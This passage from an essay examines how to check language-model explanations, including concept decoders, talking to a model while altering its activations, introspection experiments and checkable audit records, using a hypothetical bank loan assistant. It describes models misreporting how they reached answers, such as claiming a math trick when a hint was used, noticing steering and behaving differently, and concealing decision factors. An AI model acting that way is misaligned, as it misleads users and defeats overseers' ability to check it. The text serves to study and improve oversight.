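The method trains an *encoder* and a *decoder* together. The encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder works like the Transluce one but receives only this list, so people can compare its answer with the listed concepts.

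The researchers first trained both parts to predict text, then trained the decoder on the Transluce data about user attributes. The decoder could also identify gender and age, which they had left out of the second stage of training. It did about as well as a similar decoder that read the activations without the restriction.

They also tested whether the decoder, working from the model's activations, would reveal a hint that the model didn't disclose. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers such as the 9,973rd, which it couldn't give unaided, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, the model tended to claim to have used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to mention the hint. Similarly, the loan assistant might cite the applicant's credit history while its activations showed that it was using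 a note in her file.

The decoder did best in this test when the researchers removed the restriction, so the most accurate version was not the easiest to inspect. The concepts can also be hard to interpret. In one example where the model assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts had labels about the names Jeff and Luis.

A decoder can also give a false answer, so its claims need checking. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder described it as concerned about legal liability about half the time. A concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, but its label also covered full stops and references to future events, so its activity is weak evidence about why Llama refused.

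The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder's output referred to times and dates in about 30 per cent of cases, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 per cent. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons associated with dates corrected the error, which supports the decoder's answer. If a decoder's output indicated that the loan assistant was using postcodes, the bank should likewise change the postcode and see whether the rating changes.

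### Talking to a model while changing it

Kim and colleagues suggest combining such interventions with conversation, an idea they call "open-model surgery". They compare it to brain surgery in which the patient stays awake and talks to the surgeon. Researchers would weaken connections or amplify activations, and the model would explain what had changed, taking into account what they were trying to learn.

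This tests whether the model's explanations agree with the effects of the interventions. Suppose the model says it rated an applicant as high-risk only because of her short credit history. The researchers suppress its representation of the history's length and run the application again. If the rating changes, that supports the explanation. If it stays the same, the explanation is in doubt, although the intervention may have missed part of the representation.

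The researchers should ask the assistant to predict the new rating before they show it the actual one. Otherwise it can make up a reason that fits the rating, without using any information about its internals.

Kim and colleagues argue that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent under such questioning. That is plausible, but an honest model with poor self-knowledge might also contradict itself, so a contradiction would show that the explanation is unreliable but not that the model is lying. A deceptive model might also stay consistent if it could work out what the researchers had changed.

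The closest test so far is the activation-swapping experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which a specially trained model's explanations tended to change along with its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice interventions at all, by injecting a pattern of activations that represented a concept and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never reported one. When a concept was injected, Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, according to *Predictive Concept Decoders*.

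A model's answer about itself can depend heavily on what it is told. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept earlier in the conversation and removed the injection before asking the model about it. By default, the injection had almost no effect on the model's answer. When the prompt explained how a model might detect such a change, the model identified the injection in 39.9 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent. A model's failure to report a change is therefore weak evidence that no information about it was available.

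A correct report can also mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small open models more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions, which fully explained their apparent success. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying whether the prompt or an intervention caused it. If the loan assistant reported "something changed" while researchers were altering its activations, they would need similar trials before treating the report as knowledge of its internals.

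*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn to detect steering, and warns that a steered model may comply because it has noticed the steering. Its behaviour while being steered might then differ from its behaviour at the bank.

These experiments cover parts of the proposal, but none combines live interventions with a model that explains its decisions to a particular person and has a reason to deceive that person. The claim that such interventions would expose deception is therefore still a hypothesis.

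### Keeping a record others can check

Even if the model is honest, a private conversation gives coworkers little to examine together. Kim and colleagues suggest a summary as a remedy, which would work like meeting notes. The user could check it against her own understanding, and people could improve it together.

The summary would help the officer remember the conversation and let colleagues spot misunderstandings. But it is also the assistant's explanation of itself. If the assistant wrongly told him that credit history decided the rating, it will probably repeat the mistake in the summary, and he will approve the summary because it matches what he heard. If the assistant also tailors the summary to him, it may leave out whatever a colleague would have questioned.

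A better record would include things other people can test. For the applicant's rating, the bank could keep:

- the original application, the rating and the exact version of the assistant;
- the full conversation and the user model that shaped it;
- every altered application that anyone tried, with its rating;
- the summary, marked as the assistant's own account.

A second officer could then rerun the altered applications and try some of his own. If the assistant claimed in its summary that postcode made no difference, the record would show whether anyone had tested this by changing the postcode.

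Such a record conflicts with the privacy controls. An auditor may need to know that the assistant took the applicant for a frightened customer who hates forms, but the applicant may want the bank to delete that description as soon as the conversation ends. The bank could keep the altered applications for a long time, since they can be stored without her name, and keep the user model separately for a limited period, when only someone investigating a complaint could see it. This protects her better, but after that period nobody can fully check how the assistant chose what to tell her.

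### When the system might deceive

Kim and colleagues prefer inspective methods for high-stakes work partly because a conversation can leave things out. A deceptive model could answer every question about credit histories correctly without mentioning the exception it makes for certain postcodes. Researchers who study its internals try to find the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, including parts the model's answers leave out.

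This is a reason to prefer evidence that doesn't rely on the model's honesty, but current inspective methods are incomplete too. The decoders can miss hints or give misleading answers. For a high-stakes decision, the bank would need to combine these methods with tests of the assistant's behaviour, and delay using the assistant if the results left serious doubts. Nanda doesn't expect agentic interpretability to be at its best when interpreting deceptive AI.

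According to the proposal, the approach could still reduce the danger of gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any system deceiving people. Suppose the bank's officers come to rely on ratings that none of them understands. After a few years, they may no longer know enough to notice a bad lending policy or argue for a better one. Tailored explanations could help them keep up as the assistant changes. They could also help people without technical training, who can't read a diagram of the assistant's internals.

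That argument has some force, because a perfect audit by a few specialists would still leave everyone else unable to question the ratings. But it holds only if the explanations are true and the officers are free to act on them. A false explanation could make the officers more confident and less inclined to object. Even a true explanation would leave them little control if the bank punished them for overriding the assistant.

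How much checking an explanation needs therefore depends on what someone will do with it.

| Use | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| The applicant asks what a thin file is | A tailored explanation, which she can compare with other sources |
| The officer wants ideas about which factors to investigate | A tailored explanation, which he treats as a lead |
| The applicant wants to know what to change before she reapplies | The explanation and a new run of her application with that change |
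| The applicant appeals or complains of discrimination | A review by someone independent, with the original record and tests on many similar applications |
| A regulator suspects that the assistant conceals how it decides | Behavioural tests and evidence from its internals that don't depend on its cooperation |

The applicant can't do the last three kinds of check herself, because she has no access to the assistant's records or activations. The bank would have to run her altered application when she asks, and give an independent reviewer enough access to do the other checks.
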